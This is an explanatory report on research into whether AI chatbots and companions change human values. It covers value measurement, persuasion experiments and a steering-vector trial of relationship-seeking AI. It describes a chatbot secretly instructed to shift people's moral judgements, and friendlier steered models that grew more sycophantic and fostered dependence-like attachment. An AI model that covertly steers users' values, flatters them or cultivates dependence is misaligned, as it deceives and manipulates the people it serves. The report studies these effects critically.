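# How AI companions, automated education and human-AI merger could change human values, and whether people could notice and reverse it

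## What are values, and how do they change without AI?

Value change is any change in what a person or a population values, for better or worse and whatever the cause. People learn what to care about from those they live with, from those who teach them and from what they do every day. AI systems now take part in all three, by keeping people company, explaining schoolwork and advising on personal decisions. Some people also expect human minds and AI to merge eventually. Judging how AI could change human values requires knowing what a value is, how researchers measure values, and how much values change without AI.

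### Values, priorities and preferences

A value is a lasting goal or standard, such as loyalty or achievement, that guides a person's choices across many situations. Value priorities are how much weight a person gives each value relative to the others, at a given moment or over years. A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular options.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, give an everyday example that helps to distinguish values, priorities and preferences. An employer offers someone, say Maria, a better-paid job in another city, but her partner would rather stay where they are. Maria values both achievement and her relationship, and will go on valuing both whatever she decides. Her priorities are how much weight she gives each relative to the other. Wanting to stay rather than move is a preference. If her partner then finds good work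 in the new city, Maria may well prefer to move, though her priorities have not changed. Or she might spend a year among ambitious colleagues, come to care more about her career, and still turn the job down because her partner matters more. In both cases, someone who saw only her choices would misjudge whether her priorities had changed.

Here, "value" is used descriptively to mean what people treat as worth pursuing, judging by what they say and do. *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (2024), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, takes the same approach, on the grounds that one can study how technology changes values without settling what makes anything valuable. Whether people ought to value what they do is a separate question, discussed later.

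The post also distinguishes two ways a value can change. It can become more or less important relative to other values. Privacy, for example, may have become less important to people who trade it for convenient digital services. People can also come to understand a value differently. Equality can mean equal outcomes or equal opportunities, and a society could drift from one meaning to the other even if no one stopped valuing equality.

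### Schwartz's circle of values

The most widely used map of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, traces values to three requirements of human survival: meeting the body's needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups going. Since everyone faces these requirements, Schwartz expects people in all cultures to recognise much the same values but rank them differently. Even ten values can be ranked in more than three million ways, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out.

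Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so that one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict, and pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Because the values shade into each other, the number of slices is a matter of convenience. Schwartz first cut the circle into ten, and Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, later cut it more finely, into nineteen. Sixteen of the nineteen fall into four groups:

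| Group | Values in the group | Focus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-transcendence | being dependable, caring for people close to one, tolerance, concern for justice, protecting nature | social |
| Conservation | not upsetting others, following rules, tradition, safety of society, personal safety | social |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power over people, power over resources | personal |
| Openness to change | freedom of thought, freedom of action, stimulation | personal |

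The other three values are each on the border between two groups: hedonism between openness to change and self-enhancement, "face" (maintaining one's public image) between self-enhancement and conservation, and humility between conservation and self-transcendence.

The circle has two axes. One runs from openness to change (independence and novelty) to conservation (order and restraint). The other runs from self-enhancement (one's own success) to self-transcendence (the welfare of others). The last column of the table divides the values in another way, into those that govern a person's own interests and those that govern relations with other people. Values with a "personal focus" are not necessarily selfish. They include freedom of thought, while obedience to rules is among the social values.

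### How a questionnaire turns answers into priorities

The standard measure of the nineteen values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). Respondents read 57 one-sentence portraits of imaginary people, three for each value, and rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). One portrait in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* is "It is important to her to care for nature." Schwartz uses this indirect approach because he thinks people can recognise their own values in someone else even if they have never put them into words.

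Raw ratings are hard to compare, because some people give high marks to everything. Researchers therefore average the three answers for each value and subtract the person's own mean across all 57. Suppose Maria's overall mean is 4.3. Four of her nineteen values might come out like this:

| Value | Her three answers | Average | Minus her mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caring for people close to her | 6, 5, 6 | 5.7 | +1.4 |
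| Achievement | 5, 4, 5 | 4.7 | +0.4 |
| Tradition | 4, 3, 4 | 3.7 | −0.6 |
| Stimulation | 3, 4, 2 | 3.0 | −1.3 |

A neighbour who marks every portrait one point lower has a mean of 3.3 but the same numbers in the last column, so the two people have the same priorities. Rahman and colleagues then place each person between personal and social focus by subtracting the average for the social values from the average for the personal ones, so a score of zero means the person gives both equal weight.

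This subtraction can lower a person's score for one value when only their answers about another have changed. If Maria later gives achievement three sixes and changes nothing else, her overall mean rises slightly and her score for caring drops from 1.4 to 1.3. So when a study of value change finds a relative fall in one value, people don't necessarily care less about it. Because some researchers criticise centring, *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* repeats its tests on raw scores.

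Schwartz reports that all nineteen values were distinct in 65% of the 90 samples examined, so fine distinctions between neighbouring values are somewhat doubtful. The scores also measure how people rank values much better than what those values mean to them. Maria could give the same answers as before even if her idea of what makes a good friend had changed completely.

### How stable values are

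In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. They compared the order of each person's nine values at the start and end of the study, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.61 overall, 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for Millennials, whose mean age was 21 when the study began. The Millennials came to put more weight on security, self-direction and the welfare of others, and less on stimulation and power. This pattern looks much like the effect of maturing.

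These figures probably understate how stable values are. Leijen and colleagues also checked whether people who scored higher than others on a value continued to do so. The correlation fell to 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Since most of the drop came in the first year, much of it is likely to be noise in the answers (two of the nine values were measured with a single question each). Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave one of Schwartz's questionnaires to 270 young adults three times, four years apart, and found higher correlations of 0.69 and then 0.77.

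Adults' values do keep changing, though. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels covering 18 and 26 years. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, and self-enhancement became less important. In the general population, most of the change came between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, and conservation rose by about 0.4 points on a four-point scale over 26 years. That panel measured conservation with two questions, about having a happy relationship and having children, so some of the rise may reflect people starting families.

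Researchers disagree about how much of the difference in values between young and old people comes from ageing. Leijen and colleagues, who studied a Dutch panel over 12 years, attribute most of it to generation. For example, hedonism was much more important to Millennials than to the oldest respondents, but its importance did not change within any generation during the study. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed the same panel over 11 years and found that individuals' values changed until late adulthood, with few differences between birth cohorts.

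### What short experiments can shift

People's priorities at a given moment are easier to change. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change values as Schwartz defines them. The effects were mostly small to medium.

One team showed students a made-up ranking in which their peers put a chosen group of values first, and had them write about why. The students then rated those values higher and the opposite ones lower, as the circle predicts. In another experiment, which used only pictures, students at home in both Chinese and Western culture gave more importance to personal-focus values after seeing Western images (an effect of 0.40 standard deviations) and to social-focus values after seeing Chinese ones (0.43).

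Little is known about whether such changes last, because only two of the 25 experiments included a long follow-up. In one, a 30-minute exercise on helping others still had an effect of 0.43 standard deviations after four weeks. In the other, the increase lasted three months for only three of the values tested. Most participants were undergraduates, and Russo and colleagues warn that failed experiments may have gone unpublished. Nearly all the tasks also deliberately pushed people towards particular values, so it is unclear whether a conversation without that aim, including one with an AI system, could change people's values too.

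A momentary shift in someone's values is weak evidence of lasting change. A song or film can bring a value to mind, and a person who fills in a questionnaire right afterwards will rate that value higher. Russo and colleagues think lasting change is more likely when the influence is gradual and repeated, unlike a half-hour laboratory session.

### Societies change as generations replace each other

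The political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered the best-known account of how societies change their values. He argued that people give priority to whatever is scarce, and that their basic values largely reflect the conditions they grew up in. If both are true, a society that becomes richer and safer will change its values slowly, as people who grew up secure replace people who did not.

Inglehart (2008) tested this in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, using surveys in which people chose between "materialist" goals, such as fighting rising prices and keeping order, and "post-materialist" ones, such as free speech and more say at work. In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25. Inglehart followed the same birth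 cohorts for 35 years and found that they did not become more materialist as they aged, so youth alone does not explain the gap. Across all ages in these countries, materialists outnumbered post-materialists four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly ahead. By then the shift was tapering off, and the cohorts born after 1965 were no more post-materialist than the one before them. Inglehart argues that this was because economic security had stopped rising.

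The claim about early life is the weak point. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security in people's formative years had no significant effect on their later answers. Education explained the gap between cohorts, and economic conditions mattered only at the time of the interview. Tormos (2012), in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, found that each generation moved steadily towards post-materialism and linked this to growing prosperity. Even in Inglehart's own data, most cohorts ended slightly more post-materialist than they began. It seems safest to accept that a society's values change as generations replace each other, but to doubt that adults' values stay fixed. It is less clear what about growing up in a given period has a lasting effect on people's values.

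### The ordinary causes of change, and where AI enters

People sometimes change their values by thinking about them. Several experiments in the review by Russo and colleagues are based on the idea that most people hold their values without reasons, because nobody around them disagrees. Asking students to list reasons for and against caring about others changed how important they said it was. Experience also changes values, which tend to shift around events such as starting university, becoming a parent, migrating or living through a war.

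Upbringing comes earlier than any of these. Smallenbroek and colleagues note that young children take on the values of the people who matter to them, above all their family, and make values their own in adolescence. They continue to imitate others after that, sometimes people they don't know. In one German experiment, adolescents gave more weight to universalism and less to conservation after watching scenes from the film *Into the Wild*.

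Habit and tools change values less visibly. Aristotle built a theory of moral education on habit. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects research showing that people come to like an option more after choosing it, mainly when they were unsure beforehand, and that they stick with failing projects because of what they have already put in. Tools make some actions easier than others, which affects how people spend their time and perhaps what they come to want. The evidence that tools change what people want is thin. Kanwal and Tran rely partly on philosophers of technology, and say only that lasting changes in attention "plausibly" alter what people seek.

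AI can act on these causes through companions, automated education and dependence. An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, which can include a general chatbot. It becomes part of the user's daily experience, and the user may imitate it. This contact is gradual and repeated, unlike the contact in laboratory studies. Automated education is teaching in which an AI system does much of the explaining, questioning, judging and encouraging. It reaches people at the age when their values change most. Dependence means relying on an AI system for company or judgement in a way that would be hard to give up. It grows out of habit, and it could also reduce reflection if people stop weighing hard choices themselves.

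Merger, which has mostly not happened yet, means joining a human mind with AI so closely that the AI does part of the person's remembering, judging or wanting. Maria can put down an ordinary tool and ask herself whether it has changed her, but after a merger, the AI might be part of the mind she uses to ask that.

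## Can a conversation with an AI change what someone values?

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a few minutes of talking with an AI can change what people value. In one, researchers instructed a chatbot to change participants' moral judgements without the participants knowing, and reported that the changes were still there two weeks later. In the other, researchers told the AI not to push any view, but participants' priorities still shifted, then largely returned to where they had been by the next task. The immediate shifts look real in both experiments. The evidence that the changes in the first lasted two weeks is much weaker than it appears, although another experiment with a better design also found effects that lasted that long.

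### A chatbot told to change moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people, with an average age of 23, recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each person read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They rated how immoral the behaviour was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each pair of ratings, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same behaviour again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight descriptions once more.

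If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it, and if it was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it. If it was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot mainly asked questions. To make someone stricter, it brought up things like foreseeable harm and the number of people affected. To make someone more lenient, it brought up the pressure the wrongdoer was under or the chance of putting things right. It was instructed not to reveal which way it was pushing.

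High ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Low ratings, which the researchers could analyse for only 26 people, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. In the neutral rounds the average changed little, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38.

Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the influence, but the ratings are weak evidence for that because nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

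The punishment ratings did not follow the same pattern. They shifted slightly in the intended direction right after the conversation, but that overall effect was gone two weeks later. If people had come to care less about fairness, they would probably also want milder punishments for unfair behaviour. So the chatbot may have changed how people saw particular cases without changing what they valued. Teng and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their instructions to the chatbot mentioned only the immorality ratings.

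### Why the ratings might have moved anyway

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but ratings tend to move in those directions even without a chatbot, an effect called regression to the mean. Each rating reflects partly a settled opinion and partly chance, such as the person's mood or an idle choice between 7 and 8. When someone gives an unusually high rating, chance has probably raised it and is unlikely to raise the next one as much.

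The size of the effect depends on how closely the first and second ratings agree. If their correlation is r, and ratings are equally spread out both times, the expected second rating is

mean + r × (first rating − mean).

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and asked them again about a week later, with no persuasion in between. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, which is a plausible value for r, and 49% of the ratings changed. Only about 17% of these changes came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them.

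If the mean is 5.58, the average first rating in the neutral rounds, a first rating of 7.48 should fall to 5.58 + 0.66 × 1.90, or 6.83, without any persuasion. The actual figure after two weeks was 6.81. For the low ratings, the same formula predicts a rise from 3.19 to 4.00, a little over half of the rise that Teng and colleagues found. These estimates are rough, because the correlation of 0.66 comes from different dilemmas, a different scale and a shorter gap. They also depend on the choice of mean. If the mean is instead 6.06, another average first rating that Teng and colleagues report, regression would explain about 70% of the fall in the high ratings. Either way, chance could account for much of what looks like lasting persuasion.

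The average rating hardly changed in the neutral rounds, but this doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because those rounds mixed high and low ratings. Suppose someone rates two behaviours 8 and 3, and the mean is 5.5. The formula predicts second ratings of 7.15 and 3.85. Each rating moves by 0.85 points, but their average stays at 5.5. A control group that averages near the middle of the scale can therefore hide regression completely. The study's overall measure of persuasion has the same flaw. It counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as a success in the persuasion rounds, but lets rises and falls cancel out in the neutral rounds.

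Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed how convincing such an illusion can be. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of faces, and told them that the screen was displaying other students' average rating but that they would not be able to see it. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again. The usual analysis showed that their ratings had moved towards the invisible averages (p < 0.001). The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings. But Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, added a control group to the same kind of experiment and found that part of the effect was statistical and part was real social influence.

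In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the neutral rounds into those with first ratings above 5 and those with first ratings below 5. Over the five minutes of conversation, ratings changed in the persuasion rounds but not in the matching neutral ones (p = 0.045 for high ratings and 0.008 for low ones). This is fairly good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

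For the longer period, however, Teng and colleagues compared the second rating with the one two weeks later. High ratings fell significantly over those two weeks in the neutral rounds but held steady in the persuasion rounds, and they concluded that the persuasion had lasted. But the same pattern would appear if the chatbot had only brought forward a fall that was coming anyway. Ratings in the persuasion rounds fell at once and those in the neutral rounds fell later, so both could have ended at the same level. Testing this requires comparing the first rating with the last one, for persuasion rounds and matching neutral rounds, which Teng and colleagues do not report.

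### Did the effect grow stronger?

The paper also describes effects that "persist and even strengthen over two weeks", a claim based on effect sizes (Cohen's d). For the overall measure of persuasion, it reports a d of 0.181 straight after the conversation and 0.413 two weeks later. Because the same people gave both sets of scores, d should be the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which equals the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of people. That gives 0.49 straight after the conversation (t = 3.514, 51 people) and 0.31 after two weeks (t = 2.081, 45 people), so the effect shrank.

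The effect sizes for high and low ratings have a similar problem, and the likely cause is that the paper prints the standard deviation of the changes in place of d. Low ratings, for example, rose by 1.25 points straight after the conversation, with a printed d of 1.576. If 1.576 is really the standard deviation, then t is about 4.0 for 26 people, and this gives the published p-value of 0.001 after correcting for three comparisons. The other figures for these 26 people pass the same test. Recalculated on that basis, the effect sizes are:

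| First ratings | When measured | Average change | Printed d | Recalculated d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, pushed up (26 people) | straight after | +1.25 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Low, pushed up (26 people) | two weeks later | +1.48 | 2.27 | 0.65 |
| High, pushed down (47 people) | straight after | −0.50 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| High, pushed down (47 people) | two weeks later | −0.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

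The printed numbers grew because people differed more in how their ratings changed. The recalculated effects are still medium to large, but they don't grow consistently and still include regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings straight after the conversation and those two weeks later.

The sample was also small and came from one university. The researchers chose descriptions that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move either way. The pilot participants were not very sure of their answers, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. Judgements that people hold more firmly may be harder to change.

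### A better-controlled test of lasting influence

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by assigning people to chatbots at random. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever choice produced the best overall outcome. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their assigned chatbot before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone.

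In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act did more good than harm, and in the other half it did not. Comparing each person's answers gives two scores, one for rejecting harm whatever the result and one for choosing the best outcome. Right after the conversations, the rule-based chatbot's group scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group on rejecting harm, and the outcome-based chatbot's group scored 0.98 higher on choosing the best outcome. After two weeks the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean can't explain these gaps, because the two groups started with almost identical scores and it would affect both equally.

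This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's moral influence can last for weeks. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so people may simply have remembered their earlier verdicts and repeated them.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, gives some evidence that the chatbots' influence extends to issues people had not discussed with them. It added a group that judged the dilemmas without AI, and both chatbots again moved people in the expected direction. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation and restrictions on gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot lowered agreement with 10 of the 11 by making people more averse to causing harm. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on any policy. These estimates depend partly on a correlation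 between people's moral leanings and their policy views, so they are weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups would be.

In another experiment with chatbots that favoured particular values, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people to decide on changes to US defence spending (*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*). People whose chatbot framed the issue in terms of certain values made different choices from those whose chatbot was neutral. But when the framing clashed with their own values, some participants became more attached to their original choice. The experiment measured a preference about one budget, so it can't show whether anyone's values changed.

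### A "thinking partner" with no view to push

The second of the 2026 experiments, by Rahman and colleagues, came closer to ordinary use, since most people who ask an AI about a hard decision are not talking to a chatbot with secret instructions to persuade them. The researchers gave 200 American adults three dilemmas that people had posted online, presenting them one at a time. One was the job offer in another city described earlier. The others concerned an 18-year-old whose stepfather wanted him to study law, and a 23-year-old carer about to move away from a struggling family. In each, someone's own interests conflicted with their obligations to others.

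For every dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person and then answered a third of the PVQ-RR, with different portraits each time. They had no AI for the first and last dilemmas. For the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for five messages or up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the AI to act as a "thinking partner" that helped people reason without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words that the researchers had compiled from the same three models' output, and could not reply to it.

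All four groups initially gave somewhat more weight to social values than to personal ones. After the conversations, the three AI groups had shifted further towards personal values than the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These differences are modest on a six-point scale, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. They are about as large as the effects of exercises designed to change people's values.

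The change came almost entirely from self-enhancement (achievement and power). The relative score for caring about others also fell, but mostly because of centring, since the raw ratings changed little.

By the last dilemma, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. But the AI groups had not fully returned to their starting scores. Their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group's score rose by 0.11, so roughly a third of the narrowing came from the control group. Rahman and colleagues don't know why the control group's score rose. Perhaps giving advice on several dilemmas of this kind has a small effect.

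How much people liked or trusted the AI did not predict how far their priorities shifted. Seven ratings of the AI, including its quality, likeability and trustworthiness, together explained 7.5% of the variation, which was not statistically significant. The control group rated its fixed text almost as favourably as the others rated their conversations. A company that asks users whether they found a chatbot fair and helpful would therefore learn little about whether it had shifted their priorities.

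All three models moved people in the same direction, but Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants became more alike in how they ranked their values or in the advice they wrote. Both can be true because if everyone in a crowd takes one step to the left, the distances between them stay the same. By the last dilemma, participants differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but they did not come to favour the same ones. The sample was too small to rule out slight convergence.

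### Why one influence might last and another fade

The experiments differ in what they measured as well as in how long the effects lasted. Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both had chatbots argue for a position on particular cases, then asked participants about the same cases again. Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities after a conversation with no assigned direction, and changed both the dilemma and the questions each time, so participants had no earlier verdict to remember.

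A chatbot might persuade Maria that a manager who promoted his relative did nothing very wrong. She could hold that view for weeks while caring about fairness as much as ever. A conversation about a stranger's job offer might bring ambition to the front of her mind for only ten minutes, until a question about someone's family turns her attention to something else. So it is quite possible for an AI to have a lasting effect on someone's verdicts and only a brief one on their priorities. A change in general priorities that lasted for weeks would be more worrying than either effect, but nobody has yet tested whether directed persuasion can cause one.

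### How talk could move values without argument

An AI that recommends nothing still has to choose what to mention. In the conversation about the job offer, it could spend four paragraphs on career prospects and one on the relationship. Teng and colleagues' chatbot worked largely by selecting considerations like this, and it changed verdicts in the short term. Such selection might also explain Rahman and colleagues' result. They point out that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated and rich societies, which put relatively more weight on personal achievement. But none of their research questions covered how much space the models gave to personal and social considerations, so this explanation remains a guess.

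A conversation may also change what people value by drawing their attention to certain values for a while, as a song or film might. The timing fits this explanation, because the shift was strongest straight after the conversation and faded once people turned to a new dilemma. Reading about the same dilemma had much less effect, so the shift may depend on actively discussing it. However, the conversations also made that part of the experiment about four minutes longer, and the extra time to think could have had the same effect. A chat with a friend could have too, but no group talked to a human to test this.

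People might also adopt the AI's words and then come to believe what they have written. Psychologists have found that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they do and say. Rahman and colleagues found traces of the conversations in the advice people wrote. The share of content words in a person's advice that also appeared in the AI's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for that person's own conversation than for someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The longest run of shared words averaged only about one and a half content words, so this was not copying. But people who reused more of the AI's language did not shift their priorities more, so there is no evidence yet that the reuse caused the shift.

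### The missing long-term trials

None of these experiments involved more than one session with an AI, whereas many people talk to one every day. Small shifts could fade after each session, weaken as people get used to the AI, or add up. Finding out would take a months-long trial that measures values at the beginning and end.

Existing longer trials have measured outcomes other than values. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, and compared them with people who carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, and its reported outcomes concern loneliness, well-being and isolation. An Oxford Internet Institute project uses a randomised trial to study whether prolonged use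 of language models changes how people perceive one another. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people used a companion chatbot daily for several weeks. It measured self-esteem, loneliness and social needs, and the measure closest to a value was people's desire to connect with others.

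## Do AI companions change how much people want human company?

People who talk to an AI about personal matters become more inclined to do so again, and after a month of such conversations, fewer of them say they would take a personal problem to another person. It is much less certain whether this change in preference could grow into a change in values, with people caring less about friendship itself, and the trials so far did not measure that.

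### How common AI companions are

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and published the results in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without a strong friendship used an AI companion, about four in five companion users would still have a strong friendship.

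Young people with AI companions were lonelier than those without them. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Most users were not especially enthusiastic about their AI companionship. In most countries, medium ratings were more common than high or low ones, though almost half of Australian users rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

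Many more people have tried an AI companion than use one regularly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of the 2,028 British adults in its trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (Verasight, 2026) found that 35% of American adults had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users.

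Headlines sometimes turn such figures into claims about what people prefer. The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025) reported on a survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media. About a third of the teenagers surveyed had said that they had discussed important or serious matters with an AI instead of a person. Someone can do that once because nobody is available to talk to, and still prefer people.

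There are some signs of a real preference for AI company, though. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports on a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes, and 39% agreed that AI understands them better than most people. But 53% said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, so many use it partly to look after their human relationships.

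### Turning an AI's friendliness up and down

Surveys can't separate the effect of AI companions from the reasons people had for seeking them out. Kirk and colleagues therefore randomly assigned people to versions of the same AI that differed in how strongly they were designed to build a relationship with the user. The friendliest version used humour, expressed simulated emotions, made claims about its own life and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

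The researchers created these versions with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. To make theirs, Kirk and colleagues built about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They trained the vector so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely, while subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely. During a conversation, the layers that follow receive

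activations + λ × steering vector,

where λ is a number the researchers choose. They used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as it normally does.

Kirk and colleagues steered the models instead of telling them to be friendly or cold, because a user can undo such an instruction by asking the AI to talk like a close friend. When they simulated such requests, the friendliness of models that relied on written instructions changed by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while that of strongly steered models changed by less than 0.25.

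In the main trial, participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy, with an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the end. Another 1,506 people took part in a separate single-session trial and answered further questions about a month later.

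The vector that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with users and flatter them. On tests of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness may therefore be due to sycophancy.

### How wanting can part from liking

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone may keep reaching for their phone long after it has stopped being much fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same pattern in people's responses to AI by comparing the friendly versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). All ratings were on scales from 0 to 100.

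Participants rated how much they liked the AI after every conversation. In the first session, they rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because people with a friendly version had come to like it less and those with a cold version had come to like it more, at roughly the same rate. Friendly and cold versions scored about the same on helpfulness throughout.

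Wanting did not fade in this way. Each week participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure of what the researchers call separation distress. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions. They rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the friendlier ones. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a friendly version scored about 6 points higher than the others on how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Discussing emotional topics rather than politics raised that score by 7.5 points, whichever version people used.

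Long-term couples may also feel less excitement and more attachment, and few people would call that unhealthy. Kirk and colleagues accept this but argue that their participants differed because they were getting less from the relationship while becoming sadder to lose it. Participants' sense that the AI understood them also declined over the month, and it declined faster with the friendlier versions.

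The evidence that attachment grew is weaker than the evidence that pleasure faded. Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, so the rise may reflect sadness about the ending rather than attachment that grew each week. Participants still found the friendly versions more engaging than the cold ones in the final session, so they had not stopped enjoying them.

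Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and their separation distress went up or down over the month:

| Liking | Separation distress | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rose | rose | 45.2% |
| fell | rose | 23.0% |
| fell | fell | 18.1% |
| rose | fell | 13.8% |

The study treats the 23% of people who liked the AI less but missed it more as showing signs of dependence. One more person fell into this group for every 23 who talked to a friendly version of the AI rather than a cold one, and for every 11 who had friendly, emotional conversations rather than cold, political ones. "Dependence" is a strong word for some of them, because the study sorted people only by whether their ratings rose or fell. Someone whose ratings barely moved counts the same as someone whose ratings moved a lot.

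The trials also don't show how much repetition matters, because the two groups differed in how recently they had talked to the AI as well as in how often. People in the four-week trial answered the question about their intentions on the day of their last conversation, while people in the single-session trial answered it a month after theirs. A friendly version had no detectable effect in the single-session trial, which could mean that one conversation is too little, but the effect of a month's conversations might also fade if people stopped for a month. The researchers also had not assigned people at random between the trials.

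### The most attractive AI is only moderately friendly

As friendliness increased, engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI company all peaked at around λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. An AI that talks about its childhood may put people off in a similar way.

Commercial models are not far from the peak. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, about halfway between ordinary Llama and the setting with the strongest effects.

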